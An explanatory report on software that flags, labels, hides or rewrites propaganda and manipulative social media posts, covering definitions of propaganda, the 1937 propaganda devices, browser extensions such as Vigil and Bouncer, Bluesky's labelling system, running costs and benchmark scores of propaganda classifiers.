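# Automated filters that hide or label propaganda and manipulative posts: how they work, how they fail and how they can be gamed

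## What counts as propaganda, and what can a filter do about it?

A propaganda filter is software that scans social media posts before or while a user sees them and flags the ones that look like propaganda, disguised public relations or manipulated media. Flagging a post means marking it as suspect, whatever happens to it next. Some filters run in the reader's browser and change only what that reader sees. Social media companies run others inside their platforms, where a single flag can change what everybody sees.

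Machines now produce much of the material that these filters target. A New York Times investigation, summarised by The Jerusalem Post (2026), found groups in China, Iran and Israel using open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous accounts. In a smaller case, OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used its models for covert campaigns about American AI and technology policy (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). The campaigns produced many AI-made political cartoons, and PC Gamer (2026) listed data centres and tariffs among the targets.

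In an invented example of that style, an account called "Ohio Mom of 3" posts a cartoon of a data centre drinking a reservoir through a straw. The caption is "Traitors in the statehouse sold our water to Big Tech. The whole town is against it. Are you?"

A filter could flag this post for its wording, since "traitors" is an insult used in place of an argument and "the whole town" pressures readers to join a crowd. It could flag the author, if the mother in Ohio is really a contractor on another continent. It could flag the network, if thirty other accounts posted the same cartoon within the hour. OpenAI has found this pattern, with one operator generating batches of short comments that then appeared on accounts seemingly scattered around the world. The filter could also flag the picture, because the file's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it changed, shows that an image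 generator made it.

These reasons don't always apply together. A real mother in Ohio might type the same caption and make the same cartoon with the same tool, and she would be taking part in local politics. A filter that reads only the wording has to treat the two posts alike. The same filter would find nothing if the contractor wrote three calm, accurate sentences about water use. In *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026), OpenAI described campaigns that used invented journalists and a think tank to deceive people about who was speaking. In *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection*, Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish between finding rhetorical techniques in a text, which software can do, and working out the intent behind a campaign, which requires looking beyond any single text to the accounts that spread it.

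A single post usually matters little. Most of the posts that OpenAI traced to the data-centre and tariff campaign drew little or no visible engagement, so a filter that caught all of them would have made a difference to very few readers.

### Propaganda and its neighbours

The word "propaganda" comes from a seventeenth-century Catholic missionary body, the Congregation for the Propagation of the Faith. In Spanish it can still mean advertising, but in English it is usually an accusation, and scholars have never agreed on a definition. The University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?* lists seventeen definitions published between 1927 and 2015, some of which contradict each other. One from 1989 describes a "conscious and open attempt" to influence beliefs, while another from 1994 requires the persuasive purpose to be concealed.

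The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American educational body of the 1930s, supplied one of the most influential. For the Institute, propaganda was any expression of opinion or action that people deliberately design to influence the opinions or actions of others towards a predetermined end. The philosophers Bonard, Contesi and Marques (2024), in *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, object that this covers a scientist honestly trying to convince her colleagues. They prefer a definition that the philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross gave in 2002, which has three conditions:

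1. The message is epistemically defective, meaning that it is false, inappropriate, or tied to other beliefs in a misleading or unwarranted way.
2. Someone uses it, with the intention to persuade, on behalf of a political or social institution, organisation or cause.
3. It addresses a socially significant group of people.

Propaganda can meet the first condition without saying anything false. Bonard and colleagues borrow the example of a national news service that reports a battle in which its own side lost few soldiers and ignores another in which it lost many. Every sentence in the report is true, but the audience will wrongly assume it has heard what matters about the war. Propaganda also doesn't have to stir emotion. Tobacco companies attacked the evidence linking smoking to cancer with arguments that looked factual and scientific, and Quaranto and Stanley, in *Propaganda*, give the older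 example of an 1896 book of scientific racism full of statistics.

Ross's definition is hard for software to apply. Only the first condition concerns the message, and even there the defect may lie in what the message leaves out. The second concerns a sponsor and an intention, and a post doesn't have to reveal either. The intention must be to persuade but need not be to deceive, so people can produce propaganda they sincerely believe.

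There is a live disagreement about whether propaganda is always bad. Bonard and colleagues argue that it is, at least in the main English sense of the word. Da San Martino and colleagues, who write as computer scientists, hold that its claims may be true or false and its aims harmful, harmless or even good; their example of the good kind is Greta Thunberg's 2019 speech at the United Nations. The choice changes what a flag means. On the second view a flag describes a style of persuasion. On the first it accuses the speaker of something, and readers will probably take it that way whatever the developers intended. (Who gets to apply the definition is a separate fight.)

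Public relations is the management of an organisation's standing with the people it depends on. Practitioners define it more warmly. The definition that won a public vote at the Public Relations Society of America is a communication process that "builds mutually beneficial relationships between organizations and their publics" (Corbett, 2012, *A Modern Definition of Public Relations*). The PRCA (2026), another trade body, calls it a management discipline that builds trust and enhances reputation. Neither is far from what Edward Bernays, one of the founders of the trade, called propaganda in 1928: a sustained effort to shape events so as to influence how the public relates to an enterprise, idea or group.

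A company that announces a product recall under its own name is doing ordinary public relations. Bonard and colleagues count the tobacco public relations campaigns of the 1950s and 1960s as arguably propaganda, because they aimed to influence public policy by manipulating opinion. Disguised public relations, where the reader cannot tell that a client is behind the post, falls between the two. In *Operation "High Five"* (2025), OpenAI linked bulk AI-written comments about Philippine politics, posted on TikTok and Facebook, to a commercial marketing company.

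Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) places it between rational persuasion and coercion and groups the main theories into three families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason (often because it is hidden), as trickery, or as pressure. None covers every case, because nagging is manipulative but visible and misdirection involves no pressure. Emotional appeal is a poor test, since few people would call a graphic smoking warning manipulative, even though it works on the feelings. Much manipulation, such as a friend's guilt trip, has nothing to do with propaganda.

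Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the motive of the person sharing it. Someone who shares the wrong date for an election, believing it to be right, spreads misinformation but is not a propagandist. Disinformation adds the intention to harm. Manipulated media are images, recordings or videos that someone has altered or generated to mislead viewers about what happened. The Ohio cartoon, though drawn entirely by software, probably falls outside that category because nobody mistakes a cartoon for a photograph. An old flood photograph captioned with yesterday's date is misleading, but it also falls outside the category because nobody has altered the image. A filter that equates "AI-made" with "deceptive" would flag the cartoon and miss the photograph.

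### The seven devices and an old objection

People were trying to detect propaganda by its form long before there was software for it. In November 1937, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis published a list of seven propaganda devices in its bulletin. *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) traces the unsigned article to Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College. The examples below come from the original article, *How to Detect Propaganda* (Institute for Propaganda Analysis, 1937).

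| Device | How it works | Example from 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Name calling | A bad label invites readers to condemn without looking at evidence | "Roosevelt is a red" |
| Glittering generalities | A "virtue word" invites them to approve in the same way | "The right to work" |
| Transfer | A revered symbol lends its prestige to a programme | A cartoon Uncle Sam rejects a budget for unemployment relief |
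| Testimonial | Somebody vouches for the product or policy | A smoker praises the "lift" from a Camel |
| Plain folks | A leader poses as an ordinary person | Candidates pitch hay and go fishing |
| Card stacking | Omission, distortion and false emphasis tilt the case | A publicity "build-up" makes a mediocre candidate look like a great mind |
| Band wagon | Everyone else is supposedly doing it | "Vote for our candidate. He's sure to win" |

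The list caught on. Sproule cites an estimate that within a few years a million American schoolchildren were using the Institute's methods. Pupils at a Bronx high school even wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". Modern lists run to dozens of techniques, though Da San Martino and colleagues regard the techniques on the longer lists as essentially subtypes of the original seven. Detection research still uses such lists. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), for example, uses a set of labelled techniques from 2020.

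Good causes use the same devices. A vaccination campaign that tells people their neighbours have all had the jab is using the band wagon. Miller acknowledged in his article that the ends of propagandists are not all "bad" and that name calling came from both the conservative Hearst newspapers and the communist Daily Worker. The Institute therefore wanted readers to spot the device and then judge separately whether the end was socially useful.

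That answer lost support as war approached. When the Institute applied its method to British as well as Nazi messages, the columnist Max Lerner accused it of breeding "universal skepticism" and a paralysis that helped Hitler. Teachers began looking for other frameworks, complaining that the devices could not be used to tell good propaganda from bad. Sproule also reports that experimenters found that knowing the devices did not reliably protect people against changes of attitude, which is a discouraging precedent for software that underlines the same devices.

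The objection applies more strongly to a program than to a pupil. A technique classifier, a program that looks for persuasion devices in the wording, does only the first of the Institute's two jobs, and does it unevenly. Miller called card stacking the hardest device to detect, partly because readers often lack the information that would expose it. A filter reading a single post has the same problem with the selective war bulletin, because the text doesn't mention the missing battle.

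### Four things to do with a flagged post

A filter can hide a post, label it with a notice or a highlight, or rewrite it. It can also move the post down the feed, so that readers reach it later or, in a long feed, never.

One tool may label, rewrite and hide posts. *Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) describes a browser extension that underlines a suspect phrase on X or a news page, explains the technique when the reader hovers over it, and offers buttons to rewrite the text or hide the post. In automatic mode, the extension covers each new post while a language model processes it, so the reader doesn't see the original wording first. *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, describes a gentler tool, with subtle underlining for small faults, different colours for different kinds of manipulation, and an option to hide whole categories.

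The effect of a wrong flag depends on which of the four actions the filter takes. Readers can still see a mislabelled post and disagree with the label, but they have no chance to judge a post that the filter silently hides or ranks too low for them to reach. Rewriting has a different risk, because it puts new words under someone else's name. A neutral version of the Ohio caption might read, "State legislators approved a water supply deal for a data centre. Many residents object." This removes the insult, but it also removes the anger, which was part of what the writer meant, and reduces "the whole town" to "many". Vigil lets the reader restore the original with one click. Kang and colleagues know of no benchmark for testing whether such rewrites keep the meaning.

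### How often is the filter right?

Most filters use a classifier, a program that assigns a post to a category or gives it a score. Most field experiments on filtering have targeted toxicity, meaning how offensive or hostile a post is, but propaganda can be polite and factually correct.

Suppose a classifier scores the Ohio post 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter flags posts that score at or above a threshold, so it would flag this one if the threshold were 0.7 but not if it were 0.9.

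Suppose a feed of 1,000 posts contains 100 pieces of propaganda, so the base rate, the share of posts that are propaganda, is 10%. The filter flags 120 posts, of which 80 are propaganda. The other 40 are legitimate posts, called false positives, and the real Ohio mother's caption might be one of them.

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved it: 80 out of 120, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of all the propaganda that the filter flagged: 80 out of 100, or 0.80.
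- F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is about 0.73.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a useless filter can't get a high score by doing well on only one of them. A filter that flagged all 1,000 posts would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but their harmonic mean, the F1, is 0.18. Moving the threshold usually improves one measure and worsens the other, since a lower threshold catches more propaganda but also flags more innocent posts.

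When propaganda is rare, a filter's precision falls further than people tend to expect. If the same filter runs on a feed where only 10 posts in 1,000 are propaganda, it still catches 80% of them, or 8 posts. It also still wrongly flags about 4.4% of the 990 legitimate posts, or 44 posts. Precision drops from 0.67 to 0.15 although the classifier hasn't changed. This is a reason to be cautious about test results. In one dataset that Da San Martino and colleagues describe, about 10% of the articles count as propaganda, but that share reflects how researchers gathered the articles and may be very different from the share in a given person's feed.

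Kang and colleagues tested Vigil's language-model detector on 75 news articles in which annotators had marked propaganda techniques. Precision was 0.626 and F1 was 0.533, which imply a recall of about 0.46. When the detector reported a technique in an article, it was right a little more than six times in ten, and it missed over half of what the annotators had found. Kang and colleagues deliberately favoured precision, arguing that false alarms reduce trust in a tool more than misses do. That seems sensible for a tool that underlines phrases, but nearly four wrong flags in ten would be a lot for one that hides posts.

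## Where does the filter run, and how does it reach the post?

Browser-side filters are usually extensions, small programs that users add to a browser such as Chrome. An extension can read and change the pages the browser displays. The social media company's server sends a batch of posts, the browser arranges them into a page, and the extension edits that page on the user's machine, so the filter doesn't need the company's cooperation.

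### One post through the browser

Suppose the "Ohio Mom of 3" post appears in the X feed of someone who has installed Vigil, a browser extension that Kang and colleagues built at Ghent University. A script in the page extracts the caption with a parser written for X. It also tracks which posts are on the screen, so that a panel beside the feed can show the one the user has reached. When the user clicks "Analyze", the script sends the caption to a detector, which returns the type of device, its severity, the exact words and a short explanation. Here the detector might return "loaded language" and the word "traitors", which the script then underlines. Vigil analyzes only text, so the cartoon doesn't affect the result.

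An extension can also intercept the data from the platform's server before the browser displays it. This suits a filter that moves posts down, because the filter can reorder the whole batch and the reader doesn't see posts jumping about.

The detector receives the text of whatever the user analyses, so it matters a good deal where it runs. Vigil offers four settings:

| Where the detector runs | Where the text goes | Typical delay |
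|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching in the browser | Stays in the browser | Under a thousandth of a second |
| Small language model in the browser | Stays in the browser | 3.4 seconds |
| Language model on the user's own local server | Leaves the browser but not the machine | Not reported |
| Commercial model in the cloud | Goes to the model's provider | 3.9 seconds |

Pattern matching is fast because it only looks for listed words and phrases. It could catch "traitors", but it would also catch the word in a history lesson about Benedict Arnold. The language models take context into account but are much slower. Kang and colleagues timed them on 15 texts, using an Apple laptop with 36 GB of memory, a better machine than most people own. One in twenty analyses by the in-browser model still took longer than 15.9 seconds, and the model needed about 21 seconds to load the first time. Vigil stores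 its results so that it doesn't have to analyze the same post twice.

A delay of a few seconds is fine for a reader who has clicked a button, but it is a problem in the automatic mode, which keeps posts covered during the delay. Someone who scrolls past a post every two or three seconds would spend much of the time looking at covers.

The private and cloud settings have similar delays, but they probably differ in quality. Vigil's accuracy scores on propaganda techniques come from GPT-4o, a large cloud model. Kang and colleagues give no such score for Llama 3.2 1B, the far smaller model that they timed in the browser, so readers who choose privacy don't know how much accuracy they lose.

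Vigil starts from a fixed list of 14 devices. *Bouncer* (2026), by Philipose, an engineer at the AI company Imbue, describes an extension that instead lets users type what they want removed in ordinary words, such as "arrogance" or "pessimism". According to the documentation for Imbue's *Bouncer*, the extension watches X's feed for new posts, extracts their text and images, and sends them to a language model with the user's phrases. The model returns whether each post matches and a reason. Matching posts fade out and go into a list that the user can open to see what was removed and why.

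This avoids the argument over what propaganda is, because each user supplies a definition, but it also makes mistakes harder to measure. Researchers can score Vigil against annotated articles, but nobody has annotated a test set for one user's idea of "rage politics".

By default, Bouncer sends posts to a mid-sized open model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, in Imbue's own data centre. Users can switch to a commercial provider or to a smaller model on their own device. Philipose expects X's ranking algorithm to serve fewer of the hidden kinds of post within a day or two, because the user stops lingering on them. This would mean that a browser-side filter can indirectly change what the platform sends. The effect is plausible, but Philipose offers no measurements.

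A local filter can be fast if it only scores posts. In Imbue's *Bouncer 2.0* (2026), a detector of AI-written text takes an average of 120 milliseconds per post on an iPhone 18, because it processes the post once and produces a score, whereas Vigil's models have to generate an explanation word by word. A propaganda filter could work the same way, but it wouldn't tell the reader what was wrong with the post.

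### Filters inside the platform

A platform-side filter can check a post as soon as the author publishes it, using information that never reaches a reader's browser, such as technical traces linking one account to another. Most companies keep these systems secret, but Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, releases its moderation labels as a public stream, so outsiders know far more about how its filter behaves.

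Bluesky sends every uploaded image and video to an outside company, Hive. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), Hive's classifier returns scores from 0 to 1 for about a hundred visual categories, and fixed rules turn some of those scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the "self-harm" label. The user's app then hides the post, covers it with a warning or shows a small badge, depending on the label and the user's settings.

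Bluesky (2026) reported that 16.49 million labels were applied in 2025, 95% of them by automated systems. Singh and colleagues found that automated labels on pornographic posts appeared a median of 5.5 seconds after publication. Labels that need human judgment took far longer, with a median of 8.4 days for "rude" and 13 days for "intolerant". By then, most people who will ever see the post have probably seen it.

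Singh and colleagues also checked the labels by hand. In a sample of 1,000 labelled posts, they agreed that 83.7% were harmful (the precision). They agreed with every pornography label but only 51% of the "rude" labels, partly because the annotators saw replies without the surrounding conversation. They also checked 1,000 random posts and judged 27 to be harmful, of which Bluesky had labelled six, or 22% (the recall). That percentage is uncertain because it is based on only 27 posts. None of the six carried a label of the kind that humans apply, which suggests that moderators rarely reach a post unless somebody reports it.

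None of Bluesky's standard labels is for propaganda. If the company added one, it would have to choose between the fast route and the slow one. Deciding whether the Ohio caption is propaganda looks much more like deciding whether a post is intolerant than like recognising nudity.

The company already filters some text automatically. In October 2025 it began to detect replies that were toxic, spammy, off-topic or in bad faith, and to put them behind an extra click unless the reader followed the author. Daily reports of anti-social behaviour fell by about 79%. That drop concerns hostile replies rather than propaganda, and it is weak evidence that the filter hid the right ones, since people don't report replies they haven't seen.

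Bluesky relies mainly on signs of coordination and technical traces to identify covert campaigns, and less on the content of posts. In 2025 it removed 3,619 accounts suspected of taking part in influence operations, which an extension with access to only one reader's feed couldn't have done.

### Labellers and AI shields

Bluesky also lets outsiders label posts and accounts through independent services called labellers, which users can choose to subscribe to. A labeller reads the public stream of new posts or waits for reports from users, then publishes its labels in a separate stream. Bluesky's servers combine the two streams and deliver each post with the labels that the reader has asked for. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) stresses that the labeller only publishes the labels, and the app on the reader's phone or computer acts on them according to the reader's settings.

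The AI Imagery Labeler, for example, lets subscribers choose "off", "warn" or "hide" for each kind of AI image, as the guide *bluesky labels* shows. With "warn", a grey bar with the labeller's name covers the picture, and a button lets the subscriber see it anyway. A subscriber who chose "hide" would never see the Ohio cartoon, regardless of who made it.

Readers can combine labellers, and Bluesky's servers will return labels from up to 20 at once, according to the notes to *Bluesky label scanner*, a small web tool. A reader who thinks a labeller is biased can drop it and keep the same account, friends and posts, which nobody can do with a platform's own filter.

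The weak point is that somebody has to run the service and users have to subscribe to it. Independent operators were issuing most of the labels on Bluesky within two months of the system's opening, although some tagged posts for interest rather than safety. Bluesky's own moderation applies to every new user by default, but Singh and colleagues note that the need to subscribe limits the reach of independent services.

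Volunteers also burn out or fall out with their users, and when a labeller closes, its subscribers lose the filter. In May 2024 Bluesky announced small grants for labelling services (*Labeling Services Microgrants*, 2024). The two biggest moderation labellers closed the following month, according to *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024). One of them, Aegis, had recently received a grant. It served mainly LGBTQIA+ and marginalised users, some of whom accused its moderators of bad behaviour and improper labelling, and it concluded that it had lost their trust.

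*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) proposes that platforms offer users an optional "AI shield", which falls between a labeller and a platform-side filter. The shield targets swarms, which are sets of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, work towards a shared goal and adapt to the people they talk to, with little human supervision. It would label posts with a high score for swarm likelihood, briefly explain where each post seems to come from, and let the user hide such posts or move them down. The scoring would happen locally to protect privacy.

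The proposal is only a paragraph long and doesn't explain how one person's phone could detect a swarm. Detection depends on patterns across many accounts, such as thirty supposed strangers pushing the same line in the same hour, and a single phone doesn't have the data to find them. The platform would probably have to compute most of the score centrally and send it with the post. The phone would then use the score to determine how to handle the post, much as Bluesky's app does with labels. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest pooling users' feedback as an early warning system, but concede that swarms could corrupt it with false reports.

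They don't expect platforms to do this willingly, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money. They therefore favour compulsory detection and audits, enforced if necessary by shutting companies out of advertising markets or app stores.

### What an hour of reading costs

Forethought has made a rough estimate of what the most thorough kind of browser-side filter, which it calls rhetoric highlighting, would require. The tool would first break a text into its explicit and implied claims. It would then fetch the works the text cites and other background, and run classifiers for different faults, such as selective quotation and misused statistics. It would then judge how serious each fault was and choose which to show, so that the reader didn't see too much underlining. Unlike Vigil, it could catch a calm sentence that misreports its source. It would also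 need several calls to a language model for every sentence.

The sum runs as follows. AI companies charge by the token, a word or a piece of a word.

- A reader who takes two minutes over a page gets through 30 pages in an hour.
- At 20 sentences a page, that is 600 sentences.
- Five calls per sentence make 3,000 calls.
- At 1,000 tokens a call, the total is 3 million tokens.

Forethought estimated the price at $1 or more at December 2025 rates, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with more expensive models. It concluded that most people couldn't afford to run such a tool all the time, though it thought five calls of 1,000 tokens was probably excessive.

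The $1 figure implies a price of about 33 cents per million tokens, and a bill of $100 implies about $33. The cost of an hour is proportional to the price, so it halves if a model of the same quality now costs half as much. But the most expensive models in Forethought's range cost a hundred times as much as the cheapest, so the choice of model matters more than a year or so of ordinary price cuts, as does the number of calls. A filter that made one call for each of 600 short posts would use 600,000 tokens, which would cost 20 cents at the cheapest rate.

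Products on sale in 2026 fit the lower end. *The Great Filter*, an extension that uses Anthropic's Claude models to screen posts for "psychological manipulation", among other things, offers 200 free checks a month or unlimited use for $8 a month, which is about 27 cents an hour for someone who scrolls for an hour a day. Bouncer's default service has no separate model bill because Imbue runs the model. A model on the user's own device costs only the electricity to run it, though it also drains the battery. Price is no longer much of an obstacle to a simple filter, but it could still be one for the thorough version if that needs the best models to work.

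Browser-side filters also waste money by repeating work. If 10,000 people with the same extension see the Ohio post, the extension may check it 10,000 times, with a charge for each check, whereas a platform or a labeller needs to check it only once. Users made 1.41 billion posts on Bluesky in 2025. Checking each post once, using 1,000 tokens at Forethought's cheapest rate, would have cost about $470,000, or roughly one cent per user for the year. Checking images would add to the cost. Forethought makes the same point about AI-written context notes, which it estimates would cost between 1 and 10 cents per post, too much for one reader to pay but trivial for a post with thousands of readers.

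### Phones, redesigns and privacy

| | Browser-side filter | Labeller | Platform-side filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | People who install it | People who subscribe | Everyone, by default |
| Who learns what a user reads | Nobody, if the model is on the device; otherwise whoever runs the model | The platform, but not the labeller | The platform |
| Who pays | User or developer, for each reader | Labeller, once per post | Platform, once per post |
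| Delay | Milliseconds to many seconds | Depends on the service | Seconds if automated, days if not |
| Works in the platform's own phone app | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breaks when the site changes its layout | Often | No | No |

The row on phones may matter most. Phone operating systems keep apps separate, so a browser extension can't change what X's own app displays. Imbue offers Bouncer for the iPhone, but it works only if users read X outside the official app. Phones also have limited memory. Imbue found that the newest iPhones could handle a model of about 4 billion parameters at most, and it had to use one smaller model for two jobs because two models wouldn't fit. Its image detector is even larger and runs only on servers. Bluesky's labels avoid these problems because they arrive with the post.

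Privacy depends on trust more than the developers' descriptions suggest. *The Great Filter* sends the text of each post to its own server. Its developers promise to discard the text at once, but users can't easily check this. With Vigil's two in-browser settings, a technically minded user can watch the network traffic to confirm that nothing leaves the machine.

An extension can also stop working overnight when a site is redesigned, because it finds posts by their place and markings in the page's code. In August 2019, a user of Dan Teeter's Twitter filter complained that it no longer seemed to work with the site's new layout. Teeter had last updated it in March 2017. Najafi, Uluturk and Varol (2026) point out in *Social-Annotate* that tools of this kind fail silently. Their own extension collects researchers' annotations, so a failure leaves a gap in the data. A silent failure would be worse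 in a propaganda filter, because a feed with no flags looks the same whether the filter is broken or has found nothing.

Najafi and colleagues built a repair system that uses a language model. The model examines the new page code and proposes new places to look, the system tests them in a real browser, and a human approves the change. It worked on all five archived versions of X that they tried, from 2010 to 2026, missing only the time stamps in the oldest. LinkedIn's page code was too long for the model, and they didn't test Instagram, where parts of the page appear only after a click. The results are encouraging for cases where a site breaks a filter by accident, but a company that wanted to block a filter could keep changing its code on purpose or take legal action.

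### Who installs them?

Hardly anyone so far uses browser extensions that filter or label posts. Apollolytics, an extension from researchers in Zurich and Lausanne that highlights propaganda techniques, had 10 Firefox users in mid-2026, according to Jones's store page, *Apollolytics*. Bouncer has more users and has grown quickly. Chromeboard's *Bouncer Heal Your Feed On*, a copy of its listing from early May 2026, gives more than 1,000 Chrome users, and the store page, Imbue's *Bouncer*, showed 10,000 by late November. By comparison, Bluesky's default moderation covers more than 41 million users, none of whom had to install anything.

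The contrast between the two extensions is suggestive, though they differ in too many ways for a fair test. To use Apollolytics, a reader has to right-click on a page and choose "Detect Propaganda", so they must already suspect the page. Bouncer runs automatically and is marketed as relief from annoying posts. By rough estimates, about three in ten internet users run ad blockers, which also remove something people can see and dislike. Readers don't recognize effective propaganda as propaganda, so the people a filter would help most have little reason to look for one.

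Better detection alone probably won't change this. Far more people would use a filter if it came switched on in a browser, a phone or the platform's own app, or if it was built into an AI assistant they already used. Failing that, it could be part of a tool that people install for another reason. Someone who uses Bouncer to get rid of "engagement bait", for example, can filter propaganda too by typing one more phrase.

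## How well can software recognise propaganda from its wording?

Classifiers that look for propaganda techniques are fairly good at finding insults and emotional language, but much worse at finding most other techniques. They learn from texts that people have marked by hand, so their accuracy depends partly on what those people chose to mark and how far they agreed.

### How a classifier learns the techniques

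To train early propaganda detectors, researchers took websites with a reputation for propaganda and labelled every article on them as propaganda. This takes little work, but such sites also publish straightforward news, which makes them look more credible, and respected newspapers occasionally push an agenda. For *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) therefore had professional annotators mark individual phrases.

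Their Propaganda Techniques Corpus holds 451 news articles, 372 of them from outlets that the rating website Media Bias/Fact Check considers propagandistic. Annotators marked the exact words of each example and recorded which of 18 techniques it used. Some techniques, such as name calling and band wagon, go back to the 1937 list, while others are newer, such as whataboutism, which answers a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy. "Republican congressweasels" is name calling, and "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting" is loaded language, meaning words with a strong emotional charge.

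The finished corpus has 7,485 marked passages, averaging 47 characters each. Loaded language and name calling make up just over half of them. Band wagon has only 17 examples and straw man (replacing an opponent's argument with a weaker one) only 15, which gives a classifier very little to learn from.

Training usually starts with BERT or a similar language model, which has already learned general patterns of English from a huge quantity of text. Developers add a small output layer and feed the model the annotated sentences. The model produces a score for each sentence, and the training program compares it with the annotators' answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After a few passes through the data, the developers test the model on articles they had held back. The model learns whatever features of the wording tend to go with the annotators' marks, so developers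 don't have to give it a definition of propaganda.

In 2019 the best model reached an F1 of 0.61 at deciding whether a sentence contained any propaganda technique, compared with 0.39 for a program that flagged every sentence. When the model also had to find the exact words and name the technique, its F1 was 0.23.

### How far people agree

People also find it hard to recognise propaganda. In early trials, Da San Martino and colleagues noticed that ordinary annotators could not set their opinions aside and were unlikely to call a text propaganda if they agreed with it. So they hired professionals, who worked in pairs and then settled their differences with a third person.

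Before those discussions, even the professionals agreed poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce, the two pairs scored 0.30 and 0.34 for choosing the same passages, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match. The measure is strict, but these scores are still low. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to oversight, since annotators often missed a passage altogether but seldom gave the same passage different labels. However, only 53% of the passages marked by just one annotator were kept after discussion, so the annotators must also have marked many passages that they could not defend.

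In later projects, agreement between human annotators gives a sense of how high a classifier could reasonably score. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) describes a set of 1,266 Indian news articles labelled for 20 techniques. Trained annotators agreed with one another at an average F1 of 0.63, based on how far their marked passages overlapped. The comparison covered only 20 articles, chosen partly for their difficult cases, so typical agreement is probably higher. Still, a classifier that matched one annotator as closely as a second annotator did would have scored 0.63 on those articles, so a score of 0.95 is not a realistic expectation.

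People also seem to agree less about the texts that matter most. For *Exposing propaganda* (2024), six people labelled each article, and on every label they agreed less about articles from the alternative press than about articles from regular newspapers. They tended to use "propaganda" for the same articles as "fake news", "pejorative" and "exaggeration", so these readers, at least, associated the word with a harsh and exaggerated style.

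### Two competitions

Much of the progress since 2019 has come through shared tasks, in which teams train systems on the same data and the organisers score them on a hidden test set. For *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) enlarged the corpus to 536 articles and cut the list of techniques to 14, mostly by merging the rarest ones. Forty-four teams submitted results.

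The first task was to find the passages that contained a propaganda technique, and the best F1 was 0.52. In the second, the organisers supplied the passages and the software only had to name the technique. The winner scored 0.62 overall, but its scores by category ranged from 0.77 for loaded language to 0.08 for a merged category of bandwagon and "reductio ad Hitlerum" (discrediting an idea by linking it to people the audience hates).

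SemEval-2023 Task 3 expanded the list to 23 techniques and the material to nine languages. Systems had to identify the techniques in each paragraph, but not the exact words that used them. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) still uses the list for one of the largest recent collections. It also cites an early test in which GPT-4, with no training on the competition's English articles, scored an F1 of 0.11 at finding passages that used the techniques and naming the technique in each.

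### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

Large language models have since improved, but less than one might expect. *Unmasking Propaganda* reports tests of models from five companies on the SemEval-2020 articles. Each model received a whole article and had to list the techniques in it. The best, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, scored 0.636, and a much smaller model that the researchers trained on the corpus scored 0.632.

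The researchers present this as an advance on the 0.62 of 2020, but their models only had to detect whether a technique occurred anywhere in an article, whereas systems in the competition had to identify the technique in a particular passage. Several models scored about 0.95 for loaded language, which is so common in the corpus that a program that always answered "yes" would do well. No model scored above 0.21 for band wagon or 0.32 for clichés that shut down thought, such as "it is what it is".

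When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to explain each technique it reported, its recall rose from 0.71 to 0.95 but its precision fell from 0.54 to 0.37. A filter that has to give reasons may therefore report techniques that aren't there. The effect was much weaker in some other models, and Gemini Flash 2.5's precision fell by only three points.

Finding the exact words is far harder. Jose and Greenstadt (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, tested how well GPT-4 and two other models could find phrases that used six common techniques, and the best F1 was 0.16. They compare this with 0.67 for an older, specially trained system. The comparison is probably unfair, because the 0.67 looks like that system's score on passages that the organisers of a 2020 competition had already picked out. It scored only 0.49 when it had to find the passages itself. Jose and Greenstadt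 also wonder whether some of the models' false alarms were real techniques that the annotators had missed. Some surely were, given how much the annotators overlooked in their first round.

The newest of these tests, by Kmainasi and colleagues, covers about 48,000 short texts in English and Arabic, mostly sentences and paragraphs from the news. The model had to label each text as containing a propaganda technique or not. Its score is the average of the F1 scores for texts with and without propaganda. A coin toss would score 0.47 in English and 0.50 in Arabic.

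| Model | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.673 | 0.505 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model | 0.671 | 0.442 |
| A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the collection | 0.735 | 0.763 |

A small model with the right training beat two very large models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that lacked it. Both now have stronger successors, which may do better, but I doubt that a lack of raw ability is the main obstacle.

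The task is to reproduce the judgments of one group of annotators, so a model trained on thousands of their decisions has an advantage over one given only the definitions.

The same researchers found that scores generally fell as they asked for more detail. Their best scores for finding passages and naming the technique were 0.255 in English and 0.421 in Arabic. The Arabic score may be higher partly because the Arabic texts use a narrower set of techniques. The three most common ones appear in 95% of the Arabic texts that contain propaganda, compared with 67% of the English ones.

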